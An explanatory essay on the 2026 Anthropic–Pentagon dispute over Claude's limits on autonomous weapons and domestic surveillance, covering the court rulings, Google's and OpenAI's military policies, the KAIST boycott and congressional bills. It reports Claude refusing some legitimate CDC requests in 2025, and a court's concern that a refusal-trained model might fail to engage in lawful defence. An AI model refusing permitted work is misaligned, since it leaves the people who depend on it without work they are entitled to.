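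According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first treat these two limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and a contract in July 2025.

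That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

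Two days later, Amodei (2026) publicly refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. For instance, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

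So Anthropic was willing to research a use that it would not yet permit. This clearly separates research from use, but not in the way the signatories of the 2015 open letter had in mind, because the research would have brought the weapons closer to use. Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill would have to object to Anthropic's offer to do the research as well as to the weapons.

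The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. According to WFMD, he also said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If he meant this literally, neither side wanted the forbidden uses at the time, and the dispute was over who could forbid them. But "involvement" is as vague here as in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement.

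On 27 February, soon after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

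### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month in an order reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. On 27 August she struck them down, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

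Lin's ruling also shows how little a supplier can verify. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions on Claude were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model. It also could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. The Pentagon's version had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

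An appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the judges did not doubt the company's noble intentions but thought its actions mattered under the law, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage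 by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

The two courts' findings on whether Anthropic could enforce its limits mostly concern different stages, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivery, but it can do nothing to the model once the Pentagon has it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin saw no sign that anyone had meant harm. She also found that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, which gives them a chance to discover such refusals.

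Katsas's worry is still reasonable. A model trained to refuse autonomous killing might also refuse to help a ship shoot down a missile, because developers can't fully predict how a model will apply what it has learned. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind.

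A supplier that relies on its contract to limit use can't tell whether the army is obeying it. Training the limit into the model gives the supplier a way to enforce it, but the appeals court accepted that ability as grounds for exclusion.

Neither ruling had settled the dispute by late November. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling did not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic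 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant one because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's refusal limited the use of one company's product but did not limit research. It may not have prevented any autonomous attacks, since the Pentagon denied planning any and had other suppliers.

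### Who should set the limit?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. His argument has force, whatever one thinks of how he acted on it. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they can't remove a company's board. If every supplier set its own rules, an army might have to follow different rules for its maps and its missiles. A commander in battle can't wait for a company's permission. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit.

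Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a research institute allied with Trump. He thinks the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued from what a manufacturer knows about its product. An engine maker can warn an air force not to fly above a certain height without taking command of it. This comparison works for autonomous weapons, which Amodei considered unreliable, but not for surveillance, where his objection was moral and a more accurate model would make the problem worse.

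The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another company. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do this, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. The argument is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor that makes boots from using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's announcement would have done. In October, seventeen former national security officials supporting a rehearing warned that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

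The demand for "any lawful use" also came from Hegseth's memo, not from a vote in Congress. People who want elected authorities to decide could accept that companies shouldn't set the limits and still want legislators to set them.

### Google and OpenAI

A company can easily drop a limit it has set for itself, as Google did. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The Pentagon continued with other companies, and the project grew into the targeting system it later used in Iran. In February 2025 Google removed the rule on weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, and another executive defended the change by saying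 that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

While the pledge lasted, it limited what Google sold but not what its scientists studied or published. Anyone could still download TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, and use it to build a weapon. Nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge, and Google could withdraw it without anyone's consent.

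OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. On 27 February 2026, hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Under OpenAI's published terms, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. OpenAI had just won the work Anthropic was losing, so his opinion needs some independent support.

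OpenAI's clause refers to Pentagon policy. Because the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, the clause may forbid little that the Pentagon wants to do. The Pentagon can also change its policy. Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay in place even if the government relaxed its own.

OpenAI also said that under its agreement it would provide its models only through the cloud, which may matter more because the models would not run on the weapons themselves. They could not guide a drone whose connection is jammed, which is the use for which autonomy is most attractive. They could still choose targets for drones that stay connected. The company said it would keep control of its own safety software as well, which sounds close to the ability that the appeals court counted against Anthropic. The agreement restricts, at least on paper, how the Pentagon can use the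 models, and it places no limit on research.

### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers can enforce a limit themselves by refusing to work with colleagues. In February 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a research centre for AI and defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales in Australia, announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

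The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost immediately and said KAIST had never intended to develop such weapons. The researchers called off the boycott within days. Either the threat changed the university's plans or the researchers had misunderstood them, and the public record doesn't show which. The centre stayed open. Its planned work included object recognition and tracking, as well as navigation for large underwater drones, all of which could be useful for an autonomous weapon.

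The boycott worked quickly because KAIST depends on foreign collaboration and values its reputation. It would have had much less effect on a secret military laboratory, or on Hanwha, which could hire its own engineers. It was the only case here in which people enforced a limit on weapons by threatening to restrict research. The boycott would have cut off KAIST scientists who worked on medicine or language along with those at the defence centre. It led the university to make a promise about what it would develop, but put no limit on what the South Korean army could use.

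### What a legislature can require

Congressional committees have access to secret records that foreign inspectors and suppliers can't see. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, so their members may learn of a change before the public does. Another law, passed a year later, requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

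The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require a stop mechanism and a targeting record, both of which would also help inspectors. If American weapons had both, a later treaty could build on them. The House committee's version includes reviews of mission planning, which would cover some of the decision support that the Geneva talks leave out.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, proposed a stricter rule in March 2026, a few weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Her bill would forbid the Pentagon to kill with autonomous weapons unless a person authorises it, to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions closely resemble Anthropic's limits. If the bill became law, they would apply to every supplier, and nobody could object that an unelected company had imposed them.

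These proposals would limit use, and the Senate draft would also affect how engineers design a weapon, but none would stop a university from studying image recognition. Such a law would restrict laboratories if it banned spending money to "research or develop" a weapon, rather than only to "use" one.

Congress has trouble enforcing such rules during a war. Courts hesitate to second-guess the military, as the appeals court did in April when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic during the conflict with Iran. Committees can cut off money, but usually only in the next budget. The committees' secret reports also don't reassure China or Russia, which can't read them. Congress could require the Pentagon to publish how many autonomous weapons it reviews, approves and rejects each year. Those numbers would give other governments some evidence that the reviews take place, and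 they wouldn't reveal how any weapon works.
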